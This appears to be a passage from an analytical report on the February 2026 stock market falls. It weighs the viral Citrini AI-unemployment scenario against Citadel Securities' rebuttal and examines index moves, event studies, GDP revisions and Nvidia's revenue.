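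But overhiring doesn't explain the timing very well. Block had known for years that it had too many employees, and its earlier cuts were much smaller. Coding tools had improved a lot since March 2025, which could have persuaded Dorsey that the company could manage with far fewer people. Most likely Block already had more staff than it needed, and AI then reduced the number it needed. If so, companies that hired more carefully would have fewer people to cut, and Dorsey's forecast for them would be too high.

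One company's layoffs are also tiny compared with the rise in unemployment in the Citrini scenario. To add 10 million people to the unemployed, US employers would have to make about 2,500 cuts the size of Block's, with none of the laid-off workers finding another job.

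## The case that the fears were overdone

Two days after the Citrini memo came out, Frank Flight (2026) published a detailed rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, for the trading firm Citadel Securities. The memo opened with an imagined unemployment rate of 10.2%, so Flight opened with the real one, 4.28%. He argued that companies would adopt AI too slowly to cause a crisis, and that higher productivity would make people better able to spend.

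Citadel Securities is a market maker, which means it buys and sells shares and earns the small difference between its buying and selling prices. It profits from trading whether prices rise or fall, so it had no obvious reason to calm investors. It wrote the note for institutional clients and included a disclaimer that the note was not investment research.

Flight mocked readers for treating a made-up story about 2028 as nearly certain when economists can't reliably forecast payrolls two months ahead. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, himself put the scenario's odds at "maybe 10, 15 percent" on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, according to the transcript in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). The odds on a prediction market were 11.6%.

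Those odds are high enough to affect share prices. In the scenario, the S&P 500 falls to about 28% below its level at the end of February 2026. Investors who had ignored the possibility and now gave it a 10% to 15% chance had reason to value the index about 3% to 4% lower. On February 23, the Monday after the memo, the index fell a little over 1%. Van Geelen already agreed that the scenario was unlikely, so the rebuttal mattered most if it could show that the odds were well below 10%.

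### Jobs and AI use in early 2026

Job postings for software engineers on the website Indeed were up 11% from a year earlier, according to Citadel Securities (2026). The firm's own labor market tracker was improving, new business applications were rising, and data center projects were adding construction jobs.

He also looked at the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks working-age Americans how often they use generative AI. He reasoned that if AI were about to replace people, the share using it for work every day should be rising faster and faster, but it was "unexpectedly stable".

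This is good evidence that AI had not caused large job losses by February, but weaker evidence about 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasted the rise in postings with Citrini's claim that software jobs were "currently collapsing". But Citrini dated its imagined collapse in software postings to November and December 2026, so the February data could not contradict it.

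An 11% rise can also follow a much larger fall. If postings had halved since the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, for example, the rise would still leave them about 44% below their peak. The construction jobs depend on companies continuing to build data centers, and investors worried about AI spending doubted that they would.

### How quickly companies adopt AI

Flight wrote that the use of a new technology usually follows an S-curve. It spreads slowly at first because it is expensive and few people know how to use it. Growth speeds up as costs fall, then slows once most people who would benefit have it. Flight thought Citrini had looked at the steep middle of the curve and assumed that it would continue. He wrote that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." AI might help to improve itself, but companies would still have to reorganize their work, satisfy regulators and decide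 who was responsible for mistakes.

Van Geelen called this "extremely true" but said that the S-curve measured the wrong thing. It shows how many people use a technology, but the effect on jobs depends on how much work the technology does for each of them. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees use an AI assistant, and that number doesn't change for a year. If the assistant's share of each user's work rises from 2% to 20%, it goes from doing the work of 12 people to doing the work of 120.

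Flight's survey data only partly answers this. Daily use is a better measure than whether someone has ever tried AI, but someone who asks for help with one email a day counts the same as someone who hands over a day's work. Van Geelen said that in two years, the length of the tasks AI agents could do on their own had grown from about two minutes to between 8 and 16 hours. The survey also misses work that a company has automated completely, because no worker is left to report it.

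Van Geelen cited spellcheck as a technology that skipped the slow early phase because software companies added it to word processors people already had. He expected AI agents to spread the same way. But spellcheck spread easily partly because offices could use it without changing how they worked, and it didn't allow companies to run with half the staff. A company that wants to replace people has to change much more than its software. Loeber, in *Contra Citrini7*, also cited the slowness of institutions as a reason to doubt the memo, though he accepted that the scenario had a small chance of happening.

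### The cost of computing

Flight also argued that automation would become more expensive as companies did more of it. Citadel Securities said replacing office workers would take "orders of magnitude" more computing than the world was using. Trying to do this quickly would push up the price of computing, and companies would keep people for tasks that cost more to do with AI.

Suppose a task costs $60 if a person does it and $20 in computing if AI does it. If the price of computing more than triples, the person is cheaper. The investor Gavin Baker had similarly argued that the world was short of electric power and chips, and van Geelen thought this was the best reply to his own memo.

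The cost of a task also depends on how much computing it takes, which had been falling fast. Van Geelen told Odd Lots that the cost of running AI on a given task had fallen by a factor of perhaps 10 to 30 in a year. After a tenfold drop, the $20 task would cost $2, and the price of computing would have to rise 30-fold before the person was cheaper. The gap is larger in the Citrini scenario, where an AI agent at $200 a month replaces a manager who earns $15,000 a month. If $200 covered the cost of running the agent, computing would have to become 75 times more expensive before the manager was cheaper. It may not, since OpenAI's losses suggest that AI companies don't always charge enough to cover their costs.

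A shortage of computing power would probably slow automation, especially of tasks that AI does only slightly more cheaply than people. But the shortage might not last. Flight himself counted about 2,800 data centers that companies planned to build in the United States.

### Whether output can rise while demand collapses

Flight's most technical objection was to "Ghost GDP", the memo's idea of output that never reaches the rest of the economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces. By definition, it equals total spending on that output, which is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. If AI raises output, at least one of these has to rise too. Citadel Securities argued that an economy in which measured output grows while total demand collapses "violates accounting identities".

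He was right about this. Statisticians count even unsold goods as spending, treating them as an investment by the company that holds them.

The rule also exposes a problem with the boom at the start of the Citrini scenario. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* describes strong GDP growth in 2026 and a consumer economy, 70% of GDP, that "withered". Suppose both happened at once and consumer spending fell by 5%. That would take 3.5% off GDP, so the other 30% would have to grow by nearly 12% just to keep GDP flat. AI capex was about 2% of GDP, by Flight's figures, and would have to reach about 5.5% to fill the gap alone. It would have to rise further if companies imported chips, because GDP excludes imports. Yet the hyperscalers in the scenario spend only slightly more than they had already planned for 2026.

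But the rule doesn't prevent a recession, because output and spending can fall together. In the example below, AI raises what companies can produce from 100 to 105 in both cases, and exports equal imports.

| | Before | Winners spend their gains | Winners save their gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 70 | 68 | 63 |
| Investment | 18 | 25 | 18 |
| Government purchases | 12 | 12 | 13 |
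| Total spending, or GDP | 100 | 105 | 94 |
| What companies could produce | 100 | 105 | 105 |

The accounts balance in every column, as national accounts did during the slumps of 1933 and 2009. In the last column, companies could produce 105 but can sell only 94, so they produce less and lay people off.

The scenario describes a recession from 2027. Citrini wrote that by the second quarter of that year, real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation) had shrunk for two quarters in a row. Productivity could still rise during the recession. If output per hour rose 5% and people worked 8% fewer hours, output would fall by more than 3%.

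But the memo isn't consistent about this. In a later passage about government revenue in 2028, Citrini wrote that "the output is still there" and only the route money takes through the economy has changed. That fits the earlier boom much better than a recession, so Flight's objection does apply to part of the memo.

### Whether the winners would spend

Flight also gave an economic reason to expect spending to hold up. If AI lowers companies' costs, they either cut prices, which leaves customers with more to spend, or earn higher profits, which they can invest. He accepted that workers' share of income could collapse if companies could replace nearly all of them cheaply, and that the owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. But the owners would spend or invest some of their extra income, the government would tax some of it, and voters would probably demand help for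 people who had lost their jobs.

This is a stronger argument than the accounting one, although it depends on how owners and governments behave. For AI to cause a lasting slump, Flight wrote, all of the following would have to happen:

- companies adopt AI much faster than before
- AI replaces nearly all labor
- governments don't respond
- hardly any new investment takes up the profits
- nothing limits the supply of computing

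These conditions are too strict for an ordinary recession. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 without AI replacing any workers. In the Citrini scenario it reaches 10.2%, far short of the replacement of all labor. Flight's list fits a slump of many years better than the two bad years Citrini imagined.

GDP also cannot show whether the data centers are a good investment. Rajgopal, in *The $660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP*, points out that GDP counts spending as growth whether or not it earns a return. A data center that nobody uses adds to GDP while it is being built, much as unneeded houses did between 2002 and 2006.

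### What earlier technologies suggest

Flight expected AI to help most workers rather than replace them, and compared it to Microsoft Office, which people had once feared would replace office workers. He also cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by the early 21st century. Productivity rose roughly as Keynes expected, but people chose to buy more instead of working much less. Flight took this as evidence that people's wants expand and create new jobs.

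Van Geelen replied that earlier machines had always needed people to improve them, which might not be true of software that can improve itself. He also thought workers might have far less time to adjust to AI than they had to the decline of farming, which once employed most of the population and now employs very few people. He put that earlier adjustment at about 50 years.

Some historical evidence also supports Citrini's scenario. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. Lichtenberg reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this precedent with Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who had been critical of Citrini but thought the precedent could support the scenario. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute had noticed a similar pattern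 in recent US data, with productivity gains going to profits while labor's share of GDP fell.

The comparison with Engels' pause supports only part of the scenario, because output kept growing during that period. It shows that workers can miss out on the gains from a new technology for decades, but not that this causes a crash. Allen also told Armstrong that he thought a new pause had begun in the early 1970s, long before AI could have caused it.

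Earlier technologies had been just enough to keep growth in rich countries near 2% a year, and Flight suggested that AI might do no more than offset aging populations, climate change and weaker global trade. That would reassure office workers more than shareholders in the companies spending $650 billion a year on AI.

### Investors who thought share prices had fallen too far

Other skeptics paid less attention to economic theory and thought investors had sold too much. Several had a business interest in saying so. Anthony Saglimbene works for Ameriprise, a wealth manager, and investors had been selling wealth managers' shares. Bobby Ocampo cofounded Blueprint Equity, which invests in software companies. Jim Worden is chief investment officer of Wealth Consulting Group, which advises people on their investments.

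Saglimbene told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that the "doom loop" of selling could be hard to stop, but he thought investors would eventually see that most companies weren't going out of business and could use AI to increase their profits. Ocampo said people were "acting irrationally" in thinking that AI had become bad for the economy. But he also said many AI companies were still competing for customers and weren't meant to be very profitable soon, which is close to what investors who feared the spending believed.

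Worden told S&P Global that the fall in software shares had "gone too far" in some cases, and that some companies would remain well protected from competitors despite AI. If he was right, investors had wrongly sold shares of good software companies along with those of weak ones.

Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, called the selling "AI derangement syndrome". But its founder, Ed Yardeni, also described two ways AI might cause a recession, according to *U.S. stocks are being battered by 'AI derangement syndrome'* (Edwards, 2026). Office layoffs could lead to layoffs of manual workers, or losses in private credit could make it harder for companies to borrow. These are also the main steps in the Citrini scenario.

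David Lefkowitz, head of US equities at UBS's wealth management arm, told MarketWatch in *The Stock Market Is Reflecting Fears of an AI Apocalypse* (2026) that companies' underlying businesses hadn't changed much. He thought investors' existing bets were making the moves larger. Sosnick works for Interactive Brokers, which earns money when people trade. In *An AI Minefield* (2026), he similarly saw the falls as an overreaction by a market that tends to follow recent price trends.

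The best evidence for an overreaction came from the bond market. On February 12, shares of the freight broker C.H. Robinson fell about 15%, but its bonds barely moved and its largest bond rose slightly, according to analysts at Bespoke Investment Group. If AI were about to ruin the company, its bonds should have fallen too.

Bondholders have less reason to worry than shareholders, though. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and owes lenders $2 billion, leaving $8 billion for shareholders. If its value drops to $8.8 billion, the shares lose 15%, but the company is still worth more than four times its debt. The bond prices suggest that investors didn't expect C.H. Robinson to go bankrupt soon, but they don't show whether AI would reduce its profits in ten years, as shareholders feared.

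### The DeepSeek sell-off

Skeptics could also point out that investors had panicked about AI before. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes several waves of selling in the previous year or so, including over cheaper competition from China. The best-known example was in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a much lower cost. Investors worried that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

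The losses later reversed. Nvidia's customers bought more chips, and by October 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion. Cheaper AI had not reduced demand for computing, perhaps because people found more uses for AI.

But the DeepSeek fear was unusually easy to check, because Nvidia's sales would show within a few quarters whether customers were buying fewer chips. The disruption fear is mostly about software companies' profits many years ahead, so a few good quarters can't prove it wrong. And not all AI sell-offs reverse. The homework-help company Chegg lost almost half its value in a day in May 2023, after saying that ChatGPT was hurting its growth, and its shares kept falling.

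The episode also weakens Flight's argument that the cost of computing would protect jobs. DeepSeek had shown how quickly developers could reduce the computing that a task needed.

### Whether the fears contradict each other

Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management business, objected that investors were worried both that AI would fail to pay off and that it would destroy other companies. "Those two things can't be true at the same time," Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted her as saying. Fisher Investments, a wealth manager, thought investors were "trying to have it both ways" and took this as a sign that they had exaggerated the danger of a bubble.

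The objection works against one version of the spending fear, which Fisher Investments described as the worry that data centers would never pay off because businesses weren't using AI enough. If businesses hardly use AI, it can't take many customers from software companies. But most of the bankers and investors who worried about capex accepted that AI worked, and doubted only that the returns would be large enough and come soon enough.

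AI can be very useful without being very profitable for its developers, because competition can force them to pass most of the benefit on to customers. Suppose a law firm pays a software company $100 to review a contract. An AI developer can do the same review for $10 in running costs, plus $15 toward its data center. If it has no competitors, it might charge $90 and make a $65 profit.

Now suppose that several developers have built data centers and offer the same service. They have already paid for the equipment, so each would rather sell a review for anything above $10 than leave it idle. If the price falls to $12, they lose $13 on each review, including the cost of the data center, and the law firm saves $88. The software company loses its $100 sale in both cases.

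Some competition of this kind already existed. The Chinese developer MiniMax charged about 90% less than Anthropic, according to StationLM's summary of the podcast.

Something similar happened with the internet. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. The internet still took a lot of business from newspapers, travel agents and record stores over the following years, so the fears for telecom companies and newspapers were both right.

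The table shows who gains and who loses in each combination. "Builders" here means AI developers and the companies that own the data centers.

| | Builders earn good returns | Builders earn poor returns |
|---|---|---|
| **AI replaces many products and workers** | Gain: builders, chipmakers. Lose: software firms, brokers, laid-off workers. | Gain: businesses and consumers that buy cheap AI. Lose: software firms, laid-off workers, builders and their lenders. |
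| **AI mostly helps existing companies and workers, or changes little** | Gain: builders, chipmakers, software firms, most workers. Lose: investors who sold too early. | Gain: software firms that keep their customers. Lose: builders, their lenders, and chipmakers once orders fall. |

The Citrini scenario belongs in the top left, since Nvidia and the data center owners do well while office workers lose their jobs. Saglimbene expected something like the bottom left. Wang's objection doesn't account for the top right, where the spending fear and the disruption fear both come true.

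Workers could lose out even if AI replaced none of them. In a downside scenario from Deloitte, companies default on debt they took on to build AI, share prices fall and people spend less. Unemployment rises to 7.3%, and real GDP shrinks by 0.8% in 2028 and 0.6% in 2029.

If companies adopt AI slowly, as Flight argued, the top row becomes less likely but poor returns become more likely, because a data center owner whose chips last five years can't wait ten years for customers. Ken Griffin, who founded Citadel Securities, later said that AI was "almost certainly" in a bubble, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel's Ken Griffin warns AI is 'almost certainly' in a bubble*. That was consistent with his firm's note, which had argued against the fear about jobs but not the fear about spending.

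Investors could also have sold both groups of shares without expecting both fears to come true. Suppose a software company and a hyperscaler are each worth 100 if AI develops smoothly. If AI turns out to be extremely powerful, the software company is worth 40 and the hyperscaler 120. If AI disappoints, the software company is still worth 100 but the hyperscaler only 50. An investor sure of the smooth outcome would pay 100 for each. If the investor now sees a 20% chance of each of the other two outcomes, the software company is worth 88 and the hyperscaler 94. Both share prices fall, although at least one company does well in every outcome.

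Opinion was shifting that month. LPL Research's *Weekly Market Commentary February 17, 2026* (2026) describes investors' worries as having moved from an AI bubble to AI disruption, yet nine days later Nvidia's shares fell over doubts about its customers' spending. Software companies and hyperscalers both lost value in early February, which could mean that investors expected AI to be cheap and powerful, but could just as well mean that they were unsure about AI.

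## Did fear of AI cause the falls, and was the economy falling?

The Futurism headline "The Economy Is Lurching Downward as Fear of AI Spreads" claimed that the economy was falling and that fear of AI was the cause. Tangermann supported both claims mainly with share prices, but the main indexes moved less over February as a whole than his wording suggests.

### February's final figures

| Index | February | Year to February 27 |
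|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.9% | +0.5% |
| Dow | +0.2% | +1.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.4% | −2.5% |
| Russell 2000 | +0.7% | +6.1% |

S&P Global reported the February changes for the S&P 500, the Dow and the Russell 2000, which tracks smaller US companies. The Nasdaq's February change is from its close on January 30 to its close on February 27. The year-to-date changes are from the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026).

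Tangermann wrote before Friday's close, when the Dow was still down for the month. He said the S&P 500 was on pace for its worst month since March 2025. A fall of about 1% could be the worst since then because the index had fallen in only one of the previous nine months.

The losses look larger when measured from an earlier date. LPL Research calculated on Friday afternoon that the S&P 500 had fallen 1.8% over one month and the Nasdaq 5.1%. That period began in late January, before Microsoft's shares plunged.

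Seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose in February. Utilities gained 9.9%, and all 31 companies in the sector rose. Technology companies lost 4%. They make up roughly a third of the index, so their fall took about 1.3% off it, more than the index lost. The rest of the index rose slightly. Even so, six of the month's ten best-performing S&P 500 stocks were technology companies.

The worst-performing sector was consumer discretionary, which covers things people can put off buying. It fell 5.4%, although only 19 of its 48 companies lost value. Amazon is by far the largest company in the sector, so its fall probably caused much of the decline.

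### How one company moved the index

On February 26 the S&P 500 lost 37.27 points, or 0.54%, while seven of its stocks rose for every three that fell. Nvidia accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss, according to the AP's closing report, which CommBank published. The AP's mid-morning report in The Journal had put Nvidia's share at more than half.

To find how much one company moves an index like this, multiply its weight in the index by the percentage change in its share price. Nvidia's shares fell 5.5%. Four-fifths of the index's loss was 0.43%, so Nvidia's weight must have been at least 7.8%:

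7.8% × 5.5% ≈ 0.43%, or about 30 of the 37 points

The same calculation explains the earlier report. At 11:15 a.m. Nvidia was down 4.1%, which would have lowered the index by about 0.32%, a little over half of its 0.6% loss then. By the close, Nvidia had fallen further and other shares had recovered.

All the other companies together lowered the index by no more than about 7 points. If the S&P 500 weighted its 500 companies equally, Nvidia's drop would have taken less than one point off the index, which would probably have risen.

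### Other causes that investors had to consider

Reporters named at least four other reasons for selling shares that week, and each has some evidence behind it.

Producer prices rose 2.9% over the year, against an expected 1.6%, but the report came out on February 27, so it can't explain the earlier falls. E*TRADE (2026) reported that consumer prices, published two weeks earlier, had risen slightly less than expected. Bond prices also fit the inflation explanation poorly. Investors who expect more inflation usually demand a higher yield on government bonds, but the ten-year yield fell during the week. It had dropped about 0.3 percentage points from its peak earlier in the year, and LPL Research attributed most of that drop to weaker expectations for economic growth.

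Tariffs were a second worry. On February 20 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that President Trump had imposed in 2025, and a temporary 10% global tariff took effect on February 24. The S&P 500 rose 0.7% on the day of the ruling, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026), and ended the month slightly above its level on the eve of the ruling. Tracy Shuchart, an economist at the brokerage NinjaTrader, told S&P Global that the bigger problem was that companies couldn't plan around policies that kept changing. That uncertainty could have contributed to the fall on Monday, February 23, after a weekend in which investors had both the new tariff plans and the Citrini memo to read.

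Tension with Iran probably did more harm on the last day. The United States evacuated nonemergency embassy staff from Israel, and Trump said he was "not happy" with the nuclear talks. Investors who sold for this reason judged the danger well, because a week later the United States and Iran were at war, oil had reached its highest price since 2023, and Wall Street had just had its worst week since October (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/6/2026*, 2026).

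The collapse of Market Financial Solutions, the British mortgage lender, mainly affected banks and private credit firms. By midday on February 27, Jefferies was down 9.5% and financial companies as a group were down 2.1%, Mathur and Chauhan reported. Financial companies make up roughly an eighth of the S&P 500, so they accounted for about 0.26 percentage points of its 0.66% loss at that time. Fear of AI also caused some of the fall in financial companies, and there is no good way to separate its effect from that of the collapse.

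None of these four causes explains why software did so much worse than everything else. Ross reported that an index of software shares fell more than 20% from the start of the year to February 6, while the S&P 500 was flat. Tariffs, inflation and war should hurt manufacturers, airlines and shops at least as much as software companies. Josh Brown, who runs Ritholtz Wealth Management, called the shares investors were moving into "HALO", for heavy assets and low obsolescence. Investors who feared AI would buy these shares, but so might investors who just thought technology shares had become too expensive.

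Fear of AI therefore better explains which shares fell than why the market had its worst days. In the first week of February, selling outside technology was brief. By the fourth trading day, technology companies had lost more than 5% and the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, had lost almost 2%, but markets had largely recovered by the fifth, according to FTSE Russell (2026).

### Why same-day reports can't prove a cause

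Reporters writing about the market at 4 p.m. know which prices moved and what news came out, but not why millions of people and computer programs bought or sold. So they usually match the biggest news to the biggest price changes and ask a few analysts whether the match sounds right.

It is hard to tell whether news caused a fall, because the same news can accompany a rise. On February 20 the government reported slower growth and faster inflation, and shares rose. Had they fallen, those reports would have seemed a good explanation. Software shares plunged on February 3 after investors noticed Anthropic's legal plugin. But on February 24, when Anthropic presented new tools for human resources, engineering and investment banking, Salesforce gained 4.1%, and FactSet, whose financial data users could now bring into Claude, gained 5.9% (CP24, 2026). Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, took the new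 tools as a sign that AI would not "rip and replace" existing software. The two announcements did differ, but few people would have predicted opposite reactions.

### What event studies found

Economists use event studies to try to separate the effect of news on a share from the effect of the wider market. They first measure how the share normally moves with the rest of the market, then use that to estimate what it would have done on the day without the news. The share's actual return minus this estimate is its abnormal return. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of an AI announcement and the share falls 5%, its abnormal return is −3.8%.

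FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* summarizes one such study of S&P 500 companies, by the financial research firm Prometeia. The study adjusts for the overall market, company size and how expensive a share is relative to the company's accounts. Prometeia added 13 AI events between May 2025 and February 2026 to an older set.

| Sector | After AI news, 2022–2025 | After AI news, latest results |
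|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | +0.37% | −0.75% |
| Financial companies | +0.32% | −0.33% |

The change of sign suggests that investors had started to treat news of better AI as bad for these companies. But the effects are small compared with a 20% fall in software shares. Prometeia also used wide windows, running from five days before each event to ten days after it. If those are trading days, the 13 windows add up to 208 days, about the number of trading days in the whole ten months. Either nearly every day was close to an AI event or the windows overlapped, and in both cases it is hard to separate the effect of the news from whatever else was affecting software shares.

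*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a study of the last week of February. It covers 31 companies in three groups. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old computer systems. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The last seven, including Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, are the benchmark. The study centers on February 24, and its results depend heavily on which days it counts.

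| Days counted | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| February 24–25 | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| February 23–25 | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| February 19–27 | −7.6% | −4.8% |

Almost all of the effect came on February 23, the day before the study's event date. IBM fell 13% that day after Anthropic said its tools could handle Cobol, and because IBM is one of only eight companies in its group, it accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the group's average fall. The service companies fell much more than the banks, as one would expect if the Cobol news was responsible. But the Citrini memo and the new tariffs were also recent news that Monday, and the study cannot separate out their effects.

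The longest window has more problems of this kind. It begins on February 19, when EPAM Systems, another of the eight service companies, told investors that clients had been slow to settle their budgets. EPAM's shares fell more than 32% over the month, the most of any S&P 500 company. The window ends on February 27, when bank shares were falling partly because of Market Financial Solutions.

In a more demanding test, the study's author scored each company by how often its official filings mentioned terms such as "Cobol" and "mainframe". If investors were selling because of the Cobol news, shares in companies with higher scores should have fallen more. They did, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance (a t-statistic of −0.95, where a magnitude of about 2 is the usual minimum). With only 31 companies, the test doesn't rule out an effect, and the author calls the findings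 exploratory.

The choice of benchmark may also hide some of the effect of AI fear, because investors were selling Salesforce and several of the other benchmark companies over AI too. If AI fear had pushed all 31 shares down by the same amount, the study would have found no effect.

Researchers studying other AI sell-offs have also been cautious about causes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the January 2025 sell-off with one in July 2026. It describes its price changes as "not estimates of causal effects" because both releases came during earnings season and the second also overlapped with renewed fighting with Iran. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers a longer period, through April 2026. It compares companies whose shares tend to do well as AI advances with those whose shares don't, and finds that the first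 group's lead grew faster around major model releases. This suggests that AI news mostly changes which companies investors prefer, which is consistent with February, when the Nasdaq fell and smaller companies gained.

The studies make it very likely that AI news caused some of February's falls, and IBM's fall is the clearest case. They don't show how much of the S&P 500's 0.9% loss was due to AI.

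### The economy in early 2026

Share prices are a poor measure of the economy, partly because technology companies make up much more of the S&P 500 than of US jobs. The official figures available when Tangermann wrote showed that the economy had slowed but was still growing.

The main bad news had come a week earlier, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, down from 4.4% in the third (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*, 2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew about 0.4% during those three months. Economists had expected an annual rate of about 3%, investingLive (2026) reported.

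Much of the slowdown came from the partial federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, not from AI. BEA estimated that the lost work of federal employees took about 1 percentage point off growth. Federal spending outside defense fell at an annual rate of 24.1%, according to the Government of Nova Scotia's *US GDP 2025 Q4 AND ANNUAL (ADVANCED ESTIMATE)* (2026). OPB's *The economy slowed in the last 3 months of the year* (2026) reported that economists expected the economy to regain much of the lost growth in early 2026.

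Consumers had also become more cautious. Their spending grew at a 2.4% rate, slower than in the previous quarter, and retail sales were flat in December, according to The Pulse of NH's *US economy slowed more than expected at end of 2025* (2026).

The job market looked better. Employers added 130,000 jobs in January, nearly twice what economists had expected, and unemployment was 4.28%, the figure Flight had cited against the Citrini memo. New claims for unemployment benefits were low by historical standards. LPL Research reported that consumer confidence rose in February, though it had been trending down for 14 months, and that people said jobs were easier to find than at any time since November. The first sign of trouble was a weak monthly jobs report on March 6.

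BEA later changed its GDP estimates a good deal, in opposite directions for the two quarters.

| | First estimate | Revisions | Latest by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7%, then 0.5% | 0.2% |
| January to March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6%, then 2.1% | 2.5% |

The 0.7% is from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The 0.5% and 1.6% are from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), and the 2.1% is from Revell's *US economy grew at 2.1% in first quarter* (2026). The latest figures are from Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) and BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

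The economy had almost stopped growing at the end of 2025, though nobody knew that in February, and it was growing again during the months when fear of AI spread. Part of the difference between the two quarters came from federal employees stopping work and then returning. Averaging the two quarters removes most of that effect and gives a growth rate of about 1.4%, well below the 2.2% that BEA first reported for 2025 as a whole. It would have been fair to call the economy slow, but not "lurching downward".

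Growth in early 2026 was also fairly narrow. Revell credited it to consumers and to investment in AI and computer equipment, but the June revision cut growth in consumer spending from 1.4% to 0.5%, according to AskFuzz. Consumer spending is a little over two-thirds of GDP, so it contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.1% growth. The data center spending that worried investors helped keep the economy growing.

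### How falling shares could still hurt the economy

Tangermann's headline could have become true later, because a large enough fall in share prices can weaken the economy. When prices drop, people who own shares feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. If a household's $500,000 in shares loses 10% of its value and the household cuts its yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, it spends $1,500 less a year. Companies may also invest less, since they get less money for new shares they sell.

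Two days after the Citrini memo came out, Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei estimated that US GDP growth would be about 0.5 percentage points lower if share prices fell 10% and stayed down through the second quarter of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *People are getting fake news on their phones*). Goldman considered a sharp fall in shares the biggest risk to its growth forecast for the year.

February's fall was much smaller. If the effect is proportional, the S&P 500's 0.9% loss would have lowered growth by less than 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice in figures that BEA revises by ten times as much. By the same proportion, the 38% fall in the Citrini scenario would lower growth by about 1.9 points, nearly enough to cancel a year of growth like 2025's. A crash of that size would probably do more damage than that, because some investors and companies could not repay their debts.

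Mei expected a worse outcome if shares fell while AI was replacing workers without making the economy much more productive. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, warned that "tail risks", meaning unlikely but very harmful outcomes, were increasing because growth was slowing while more of it came from AI. He thought a recession would become more likely if AI disappointed, but that AI could also disrupt the economy and markets if it succeeded so well that unemployment jumped. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics was more worried about the markets, which he thought speculation had increasingly tainted. He wrote that this was one of the times when "falling asset prices threaten an already vulnerable economy".

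Fear could also do harm without any fall in share prices. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Robert Shiller argued in June that if millions of people act on gloomy expectations, "fear can actually help birth the reality" (Fortune, 2026). For example, office workers who expect AI to take their jobs might put off buying a house or a car, and the companies that sell them would then need fewer employees. There was little sign of this in February. LPL Research noted that people were planning to spend more on restaurants and travel, which are among the first things a worried household would cut.

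## Has the spending on AI paid back so far?

By December 2026 it was too early for the AI spending that investors had doubted in February to have paid back, because data centers take years to earn back what they cost. But companies' accounts show whether customers kept buying, how fast income was growing, and where the money came from in the meantime.

### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's customers did not cut back. The company reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion in February, about $81.5 billion for the next quarter, $96.2 billion in August and $115.8 billion on November 17. Its latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, 52% higher than the profit it reported in February, which had failed to impress investors.

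Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other data center customers, including smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, accounted for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

These sales show that customers were spending, but not that they were earning the money back. If a cloud company buys a $100 server, Nvidia records the revenue at once, while the buyer may need five years to find out whether the purchase paid off. Nvidia's revenue is the same whether the server goes on to earn $150 or $50, and whether the buyer paid with profits or with a loan.

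Repeat orders are some evidence of payback, since the hyperscalers can see how busy their existing chips are and would have little reason to double their orders if those chips stood idle. But executives had also said they were afraid of spending too little, and that fear would lead to the same orders.

Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 and raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That quarter has an extra week. Over the usual 13 weeks, the revenue forecast would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than the quarter before, though Nvidia usually beats its forecasts.

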